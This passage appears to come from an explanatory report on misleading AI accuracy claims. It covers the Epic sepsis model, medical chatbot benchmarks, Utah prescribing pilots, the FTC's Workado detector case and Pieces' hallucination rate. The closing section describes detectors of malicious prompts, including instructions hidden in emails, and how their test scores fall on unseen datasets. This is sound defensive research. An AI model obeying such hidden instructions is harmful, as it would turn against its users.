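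Michigan researchers measured this effect in 2024, using scores for 77,000 adults in their hospitals, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they included only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than chance, when they included only those made before a blood culture was ordered. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the computer scientist Jenna Wiens says her team suspects that some of the data the model uses reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

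The drop alone does not prove this, because a record also contains fewer test results early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. But for a hospital that wants an early warning, the reason for the drop matters less than the drop itself, because the 0.87 measures how well the score agrees with doctors who already know the patient has sepsis.

The share of alerts that count as right also depends on timing. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits that began in two public emergency departments in Houston. The original model sent alerts in 7,183 of them. Of these alerts, 31% were right if sepsis at any point in the stay counted, but 7.6% were right if sepsis had to follow within six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

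### Hospitals with sicker patients

The model also works better in some hospitals than in others. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023) covers more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less ill.

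Part of this happens because AUROC compares patients who have sepsis with everyone who doesn't. Suppose a model ranks a sepsis patient above 95% of the patients without sepsis whom the emergency department sends home, but above only 75% of those it admits. If the two groups without sepsis are the same size, the AUROC is 0.85. If 80% of the patients without sepsis are admitted, it is 0.79, although each patient's score is unchanged. The figures from Mass General Brigham fit this pattern. The redesigned model's AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 over all encounters, two thirds of which ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, it was 0.75.

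The model's performance can differ between hospitals by as much as the gap found in the 2021 study. When researchers later tested the original model at four health systems, using the same sepsis definition and timing rules, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so a vendor could honestly have reported either figure.

### Epic's replies

In 2021 Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the Michigan analysis had ignored the tuning a hospital has to do before using the model. Epic said the low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also denied that the model was secret, saying administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula.

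A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the two thirds of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also does not explain the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds. Dutta and colleagues describe the original model's weights as static, so a hospital could have changed when the model sent alerts, but not how it ranked patients.

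Two years later, a study of five other hospitals found that the model's alerts came later than those from two simple clinical checklists. Epic answered in Becker's Hospital Review that the study had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers did, and that a lower one would give earlier alerts. Each reply is correct on its own, but a hospital can choose only one threshold, so it cannot both raise it to avoid false alarms, as recommended in the first reply, and lower it to avoid delay, as recommended in the second.

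In 2022 Epic released a second version of the model. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a measurable decline in organ function. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients. These changes respond to the criticisms about definitions and differences between hospitals.

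### The redesigned model in four health systems

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) added to the evidence about the original model by pooling outside tests of several Epic tools, including ones that predict readmission and missed appointments. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the review covered 22 studies and 2.3 million patients, and that the sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65, below the range of uncertainty Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, and pointed to a new validation of the current one.

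That validation supports Epic on several points. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained the second version on their own data and put it into use. Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh had both worked on the critical study of 2021. For each system, the researchers used the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

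| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The new version did better than the old one at every system and every threshold. Epic's own tests had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the outside results were close to that or higher. The scores also depended less on doctors' actions. When Wong and colleagues limited the analysis to scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell by only one to three points.

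Dutta and colleagues likewise conclude that the new version kept its accuracy before clinicians had recognised sepsis, but their figures are less clear. Under Sepsis-3, excluding scores made after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference, but excluding those made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of the alerts' precision improved at the same time, though it also depends on how common sepsis is.

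A hospital outside the four systems still couldn't use their results to predict its own. The same alert threshold caught different shares of sepsis cases in different places. To catch 60% of cases, Emory needed a threshold of 37 and Michigan needed 14. A higher AUROC did not make alerts more dependable either. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

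The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The new model can't score people reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model gave warning of about 42% of cases there.

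Another bias may have made the model look more accurate than it was. Staff could see the alerts, and an alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Because these are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, a false alarm could end up recorded as a case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect unlikely.

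### One patient or one prediction

Most of these figures are based on one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began, whereas staff receive a stream of alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated both patient-level and prediction-level figures for 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system near Boston. They used the second version of the model without local retraining.

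For the per-patient figure, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. For the hourly figure, they looked at every hour of each stay from the second hour on, took the highest score of the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

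Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. If a patient sets off a false alarm on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the calculation leaves out Monday's alarm. Patients without sepsis also tend to have short stays, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm. The hourly method has weaknesses too, since its results depend on the chosen time windows. Wong and colleagues calculated their own prediction-level figures with a 12-hour window and got an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85, a much smaller drop than at Tufts. Even so, staff there would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

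People stop responding to alarms that are usually false. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. As a remedy, Wong and colleagues recommend muting further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first. In their simulation, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts. In the Tufts data, however, muting for eight hours lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53, because many patients who later developed sepsis had set off a false alarm early in their stay, and muting then silenced the alerts that would have mattered.

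### A model that kept its accuracy

A model's accuracy doesn't always fall when it moves to a new hospital. Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch uses deep learning on vital signs, medication and other data. Starting in 2016, staff there designed the emergency department's procedures around it. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at each.

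This is good evidence that a sepsis model can keep its accuracy in a different kind of hospital. The results can't be fairly compared with the hospital-wide figures for Epic's model, because sepsis is easier to predict in emergency departments. Duke researchers also took part in the test, which used past records. Alerts were again imprecise despite a high AUROC. The area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages the share of correct alerts over all thresholds, was 0.18 to 0.25. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, notes that such results remain uncommon among models of this kind.

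### Less accurate than reported, but possibly useful

A model can also miss its advertised accuracy and still improve care. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a children's health system where emergency department nurses who received an alert called the team together for a quick discussion. The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported. After the alerts began, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the difference for antibiotics could be due to chance. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could also be due to chance.

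The researchers compared the periods before and after the change, so something else may have sped up treatment. The team discussions could have helped even if the alerts that prompted them were often wrong. Dutta and colleagues mention a similar study of Epic's original model, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after alerts began. They consider that study prone to bias, partly because staff watching for sepsis also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues set out to test whether the new model helps patients, which is a separate question from how accurate it is.

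### Testing before the alarm goes live

Some hospitals now run a sepsis model silently before they use it in care. The software scores every patient in real time, but staff don't see the scores, so the scores can't affect treatment or the recorded diagnoses. Mass General Brigham retrained the second version on about 250,000 of its own encounters from 2023, then ran it silently for almost six months in 2024. During that time, Dutta and colleagues checked its accuracy by sepsis definition, ward and patient group, and watched for weekly changes.

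A hospital can run the model silently to see the consequences of each threshold before choosing one. At a threshold of 9, the model would have flagged 21% of encounters at Mass General Brigham and caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. About one in nine flagged patients would have had sepsis. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best balance was at 18, where one in five flagged patients had sepsis, but the model caught only 69% of cases. Tufts also ran the model silently, starting from a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation.

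The four hospital systems Wong and colleagues studied could not do this with both versions, because they already depended on the original model's alerts for patient care. A hospital in that position can at least keep the old model running in the background and compare the two, as these four did. Wong and colleagues also advise hospitals to plan what happens after an alert, for example by having a nurse examine the patient before treatment starts.

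Epic says it advises customers to validate its models locally, but according to Wong and colleagues, many hospitals install such tools without doing so. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model, compared with 95 on the new one. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published with the first Michigan study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) called on health systems to support data scientists who can validate models locally, and warned that more complex models might be too hard for a hospital to check alone.

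Sample size is another obstacle. A hospital can use the rural clinic's X-ray formula to calculate a lower bound on the share of sepsis cases the alarm catches, but only patients with sepsis count towards the sample. If the alarm catches 180 of 300 cases, or 60%, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the true share is at least 53%. At a sepsis rate of 3%, collecting 300 cases takes about 10,000 encounters. After 1,000 encounters, the hospital would have about 30 cases, and a catch rate of 60% would support a lower bound of only 38%.

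## Medical exam scores and chatbots used by patients

A hospital could check Epic's sepsis model against its own records because the model had one narrow task. A chatbot built on a language model answers whatever medical question a patient types, and hospitals have no records of the right answers. Researchers and developers therefore used existing multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams to test these systems.

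A typical medical exam question describes a patient's symptoms, history and test results, then asks for the diagnosis or the best next step. MedQA, a collection of such questions released in 2021, became a standard benchmark. A human needs about 60% to pass. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led study by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, reports that language models now get nearly perfect scores on licensing exams. In October 2026 Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, said that AI had become very good at getting "a 100% pass rate" on multiple-choice tests (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*). Once every leading model scores close to 100% on a test, it can't even be used to rank them.

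Bean and colleagues write that developers often use such benchmarks to ensure that a model is safe and reliable before release. Some people in health care have proposed chatbots as a "new front door" for patients. In a 2024 survey, one in six American adults said they consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month.

A medical exam score is a proxy for how well someone cares for patients. It works reasonably well for human doctors because those who pass have usually also spent years working with patients under supervision, and the exam is only one of several requirements. A language model can pass without any of that experience.

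### What the questions test

Some medical benchmark questions include an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) altered these questions to find out how models arrive at their answers. They ran five scored stress tests on six models. The table shows the results for GPT-5, one of the best models at the time. The JAMA row uses questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, and the other rows use questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Guessing would give 20% on the 175 questions for which clinicians had agreed that the image was essential.

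| Change to the questions | Number of questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image (NEJM) | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image (JAMA) | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove an essential image | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Reorder the options, image shown | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Reorder the options, image removed | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Replace all four wrong options, image shown | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
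| Replace all four wrong options, image removed | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Swap in an image that fits a wrong option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

GPT-5 answered 37.7% of these questions correctly without the images they depend on. When Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, its accuracy fell to chance, so the original options must have helped it guess. Models may have learned which diagnoses tend to appear together, or they may have seen the questions before, since many of the questions are online. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which would be better behaviour in a clinic.

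The evidence that models are sensitive to formatting is weaker. Gu and colleagues write in their abstract that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes", but when the options were reordered, GPT-5 answered only ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the image, and eight more with it. They attribute the gain partly to random variation, which could also explain much of the loss. The image swap had a larger effect, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

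Gu and colleagues also examined the models' explanations and found correct answers that the models had justified by describing features that were not in the image. They combined the five scored tests into a robustness score, which is also diagnostic and doesn't measure how patients fare. Newer models did better even on the altered questions, which the researchers take as a sign of real but modest progress.

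To find out what the six benchmarks measure, three board-certified clinicians rated each one on ten aspects, such as how many steps of reasoning the questions need and whether someone could answer without the image. Only the NEJM questions needed both complex reasoning and close reading of images. The JAMA questions needed reasoning, but the text was mostly enough to answer them. VQA-RAD, PMC-VQA and MIMIC-CXR depended on the image but needed little reasoning. OmniMedVQA was low on both, and GPT-5 scored 87% on it, its highest result on any of the benchmarks scored by accuracy. A developer who quotes an average over such tests is combining scores for different skills.

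### Members of the public with a chatbot

Even a model that answers exam questions for the right reasons has to work with patients, who don't describe their condition in clear, organized paragraphs. Bean and colleagues tested this interaction with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems that can arise at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

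The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If the chatbot users named a relevant condition in a third of cases, for example, the control group did so in about 47%.

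The models were much less accurate at choosing what to do, picking the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on their own. People using them were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients and had no pain or fear, so real patients might try harder or describe their symptoms differently. This makes the exact percentages uncertain, but the control group was acting too, so the acting can't easily explain why the chatbot users did worse. The age of the models matters more, since all three are long out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them will also do better.

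### Where the answers were lost

The transcripts show that accuracy fell when people described the problem to the model and again when they decided which of its suggestions to accept. The table gives the share of cases with at least one relevant condition.

| | Model alone | Mentioned in the conversation | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
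| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. The differences between models in conversation are small enough to be due to chance, but a buyer who picked the model with the best score alone would have seen no benefit in conversation.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. A doctor would have asked for the missing information, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

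The models also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model advised a user in Britain to call both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Users then had to choose among the suggestions. The model's replies contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than random choice. Random choice would also have lost some of the right answers, because users listed fewer conditions than the replies contained. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

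Doctors using AI can also do worse than the AI does alone. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which this happened. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it. In the other, doctors using a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one.

### Exams and simulated patients as forecasts

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests could have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on those questions with its users' accuracy in the scenarios. The model scored higher than its users in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

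The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so a developer could not use them to predict in which scenarios people would do well or badly. A constant gap between the two would have been a smaller problem, because a developer could subtract it. On this evidence, the exam does not even rank topics by how well users will do. Three models are too few to test how well it ranks models.

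A common alternative is to have a second language model play the patient. The researchers ran 300 such conversations with the same scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the human results. The simulated patients' answers also varied far less than people's do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

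For choosing a course of action, a simulated score 10 points higher corresponded to a human score only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores showed no relationship. In an article in the eye-care magazine mivision (2026), the senior author, Adam Mahdi, compares the testing that chatbots need to the clinical trials required for new drugs.

### Microsoft's simulated cases

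The strongest recent results for medical AI come from a test designed to be harder than an exam. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) argue that multiple-choice questions overstate a model's competence because they supply all the relevant findings in advance. They built the test by turning 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive ones. Eric Horvitz and Matthew Lungren worked on both this paper and *The Illusion of Readiness*.

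The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If the file lacks a test result, the Gatekeeper invents one that fits the case, because an answer of "not available" would show that the question wasn't leading toward the diagnosis. Another language model grades the final diagnosis, and the software adds up the cost of the tests.

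Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One, for example, keeps a list of likely diagnoses, and another argues against the current favourite. In 2025 the system reached 85.5% accuracy at its most accurate setting, while experienced physicians averaged 20%. Most of that ability came from the underlying model, OpenAI's o3, which scored 78.6% on its own, though the panel could match that score while spending less than a third as much on tests. King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system's accuracy was more than four times that of the physicians.

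The version that *Science* published on October 22, 2026 gives a fairer comparison. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the NEJM cases, while physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. But the physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally give cases as puzzling as the NEJM ones to specialists.

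These results don't contradict the Oxford study, because the Gatekeeper removes the step at which the Oxford participants lost information. It answers every sufficiently specific question accurately and in clinical language, without omitting symptoms as a patient might by forgetting them or thinking them unimportant. MAI-DxO's diagnosis also goes to a grader that has the correct answer, whereas a patient would have to decide whether to believe it. The results are good evidence that MAI-DxO can choose what to ask and interpret the answers, but they don't show how much of the 83% would remain if an anxious patient were typing the replies.

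Humans have done better in other simulations. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models in simulated psychiatric consultations. On objective measures of clinical skill, medical trainees beat the best specialised medical model by 27 points on average, and experts beat it by 37. The best models were rated higher than the experts for expressing empathy and choosing suitable treatment. Given the Oxford result, neither this study nor Microsoft's can be used to predict what happens with real patients.

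Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talk to MAI-DxO themselves. Researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. This will test whether the system can get the information it needs from a patient, but agreement with a physician is still only an indirect measure of whether the patient gets better.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

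Utah gathers some of its evidence by letting companies treat patients under supervision. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can temporarily suspend particular state rules for a company and monitor the results.

Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, was an early participant. According to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, the company told regulators that its AI's treatment plans matched those of human clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The figure is the company's own, and planning treatment in urgent care is different work from renewing prescriptions.

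The pilot has begun to produce more relevant evidence. In early data presented by the State of Utah, clinicians reviewing the renewals agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That comparison is more useful than an agreement rate alone, because competent doctors often disagree. The state has also started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list of those the AI may renew.

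In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system write new prescriptions. Nolla Health's app treats acne in adults. It uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to choose from a fixed list of treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician checks and approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
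2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample of prescriptions once a week.

This design avoids some of the losses in the Oxford study. Patients don't have to decide which symptoms to mention in a free conversation or pick the right treatment from several suggestions. Physicians also check the system before its use widens, which didn't happen with Epic's sepsis model.

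In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla, the state wrote that the deal "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI. The headline of Bruce's (2026) news report, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, can make the deal sound like more than it is. The agreement lasts 12 months, bars Nolla from implying that the state endorses its product, and stops it from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, notes that Utah can waive only its own rules, and asks whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

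Nolla says licensed clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Like Doctronic's 99.2%, this figure measures agreement with clinicians, not whether patients' skin improved. The physicians in the first stage also see the AI's proposal before they decide, which may make them more likely to agree with it.

The number of patients limits what each stage can show. If physicians find no unsafe prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If they find none among 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. Both figures assume that later patients resemble the earlier ones. The weekly sample is a slower check. If one prescription in 200 were unsafe and physicians reviewed 20 a week, they would take about ten weeks on average to find the first one.

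## Text detectors advertised at high accuracy

People who buy software online usually have only the seller's accuracy figures to go on, and a figure can be correct for the data it was measured on but wrong for the buyer's. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, settled a case about such a figure for a text detector.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sells tools for producing marketing text. Its AI Content Detector colours each sentence red, orange or green, depending on how machine-written it seems. Limited use was free, and for about a year unlimited use cost $49 a month. Workado advertised that the detector could predict "with 98.3% accuracy" whether text came from a person or a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Bard. It also said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries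 and essays.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build or train the model behind its product. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

The 98.3% came from the students' tests on held-out academic text. The FTC does not dispute that result, which is an ordinary measure of accuracy on source data. But Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain prose, and never tested it on such text. The students had published tests of their model on non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human-written and machine-written texts was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the machine-written ones.

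The FTC was less careful with these figures in its April 2025 announcement. It gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and Chris Mufarrige, who runs its consumer protection bureau, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. If the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% detection rate for AI text come from one test with equal numbers of each kind, the detector must have been right about 95.8% of the human texts and wrongly flagged only about 4%. The comparison is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether a detector will notice machine-written copy, which is how the complaint uses it, but a student accused of cheating would care more about how often human writing is wrongly flagged.

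### What a true 98% would mean

Suppose a detector really is right 98% of the time, on both human and machine-written text. A school runs 1,000 essays through it, and 5% of them are machine-written:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Written by a student | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 49 of the 68 flags are correct, or 72%. The other 19 fall on students who wrote their own essays.

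The share of flags that are correct depends on the *base rate*, here the share of essays that are machine-written. If half the essays were machine-written, as in the Norwegian students' training data, 98% of the flags would be correct. If only 1% of the essays were machine-written, about a third of the flags would be correct. The seller can't know each school's base rate, and the school usually doesn't either.

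The school would also find it hard to notice that a detector was much worse than advertised. With the lower figures for non-academic text, 53.2% and 95.8%, the detector would flag about 67 of the 1,000 essays, almost the same number as before, but only about 27 of those flags would be correct. Overall accuracy would still be about 94%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 95%.

### What the order requires

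The FTC finalized its *Decision and Order* against Workado in August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order includes no fine for its past claims. It prohibits Workado from making any claim about how well its products detect AI-generated content unless the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it at the time. The evidence must come from tests or other research that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable.

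The order sets no minimum accuracy, so Workado could advertise a figure of 75% if it had good evidence. The company must keep records of the test data, including their sources, the mix of human- and machine-written examples, and the steps taken to avoid overlap with the training data. It must also keep any documents explaining why the test data suit the product's expected uses. Workado would have struggled to write such an explanation for its original claim, because research abstracts are a poor test of a product for marketers.

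Customers may never see these records. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a further requirement that Workado post a statement of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order's definitions refer to a provision with that purpose, but the order doesn't contain one. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one of them also wanted Workado to publish its detector's accuracy. The FTC declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. Workado has to email its subscribers about the settlement, but the prescribed text includes neither the 74.5% nor the 53.2%.

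The FTC's order requires Workado to have evidence recent enough to support any claim it makes, and Workado can also comply by making no claim. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* interprets the order more strictly, as forcing Workado to repeat its tests and update its software whenever it makes a claim. CyberScoop is right that old results go out of date, because new language models write differently from the ones a detector has learned to recognise. So a detector can lose accuracy even if its customers keep submitting the same kind of text.

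### Severe hallucinations in hospital summaries

A 2024 Texas case involved a figure that was much harder for outsiders to check. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses a language model to summarise hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Hallucinations are false but plausible statements that language models sometimes produce. In a September 2024 press release announcing a settlement with Pieces, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's office said its investigation had found the company's metrics "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces patient data in real time.

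The advertised rate covers only hallucinations that Pieces classifies as severe, under a system it says took several years to develop. The company told Legal Newsline that no industry-wide classification exists for hospital summaries (*AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, 2024). Without one, a hospital can't compare the rate with a competitor's, and a company can lower its rate either by improving the summaries or by narrowing the definition of "severe". The hospital also needs to know whether the 100,000 refers to summaries, sentences or individual statements.

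Even with an agreed definition, confirming a rate this low requires checking a very large sample. If the figure refers to summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 of them and find no severe hallucination to say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 per 100,000. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so there were enough to sample. But someone would have had to compare each summary in the sample with the patient's record.

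The settlement carries no financial penalty. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy properly, explain more clearly how it describes their performance, and tell customers how the products could cause harm. It must also make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on the summaries.

Pieces denies any wrongdoing and says it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It also says Paxton's press release misrepresents the agreement. According to Pieces, the agreement concerns only how the company reported the rate and doesn't mention safety. The press release gives no corrected rate, so the case does not establish how often the summaries were wrong. The evidence against Workado was stronger, because anyone could look up the test results that contradicted its advertisements.

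### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Even if Workado had trained and tested its detector on blog posts, encyclopedia entries, essays and research abstracts together, the test score could still have overstated the detector's accuracy for new customers. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows this problem in detectors that screen a language model's incoming prompts for malicious ones, such as requests for harmful material or instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email.

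Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, gathered 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detectors were simple classifiers that used a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt.

Researchers usually test such classifiers by cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat this until they have tested on each part. No prompt is in both the training and test data at once, but prompts from every dataset are in both. Leave-one-dataset-out testing separates whole datasets instead:

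1. Set one dataset aside, for example a collection of office emails.
2. Train the classifier on all the other datasets.
3. Test it on the one set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been set aside once.

Each dataset thus takes a turn standing in for a new customer's data. Researchers had long used this design for other tasks, but Fomin found that those studying malicious prompts had not adopted it. The table shows the AUROC for classifiers built on four language models.

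| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The fall is 8.4 points for Llama and about twice that for the smaller Qwen model. The classifiers built on Qwen did slightly better than the one built on Llama in cross-validation, but much worse on datasets they had not been trained on.

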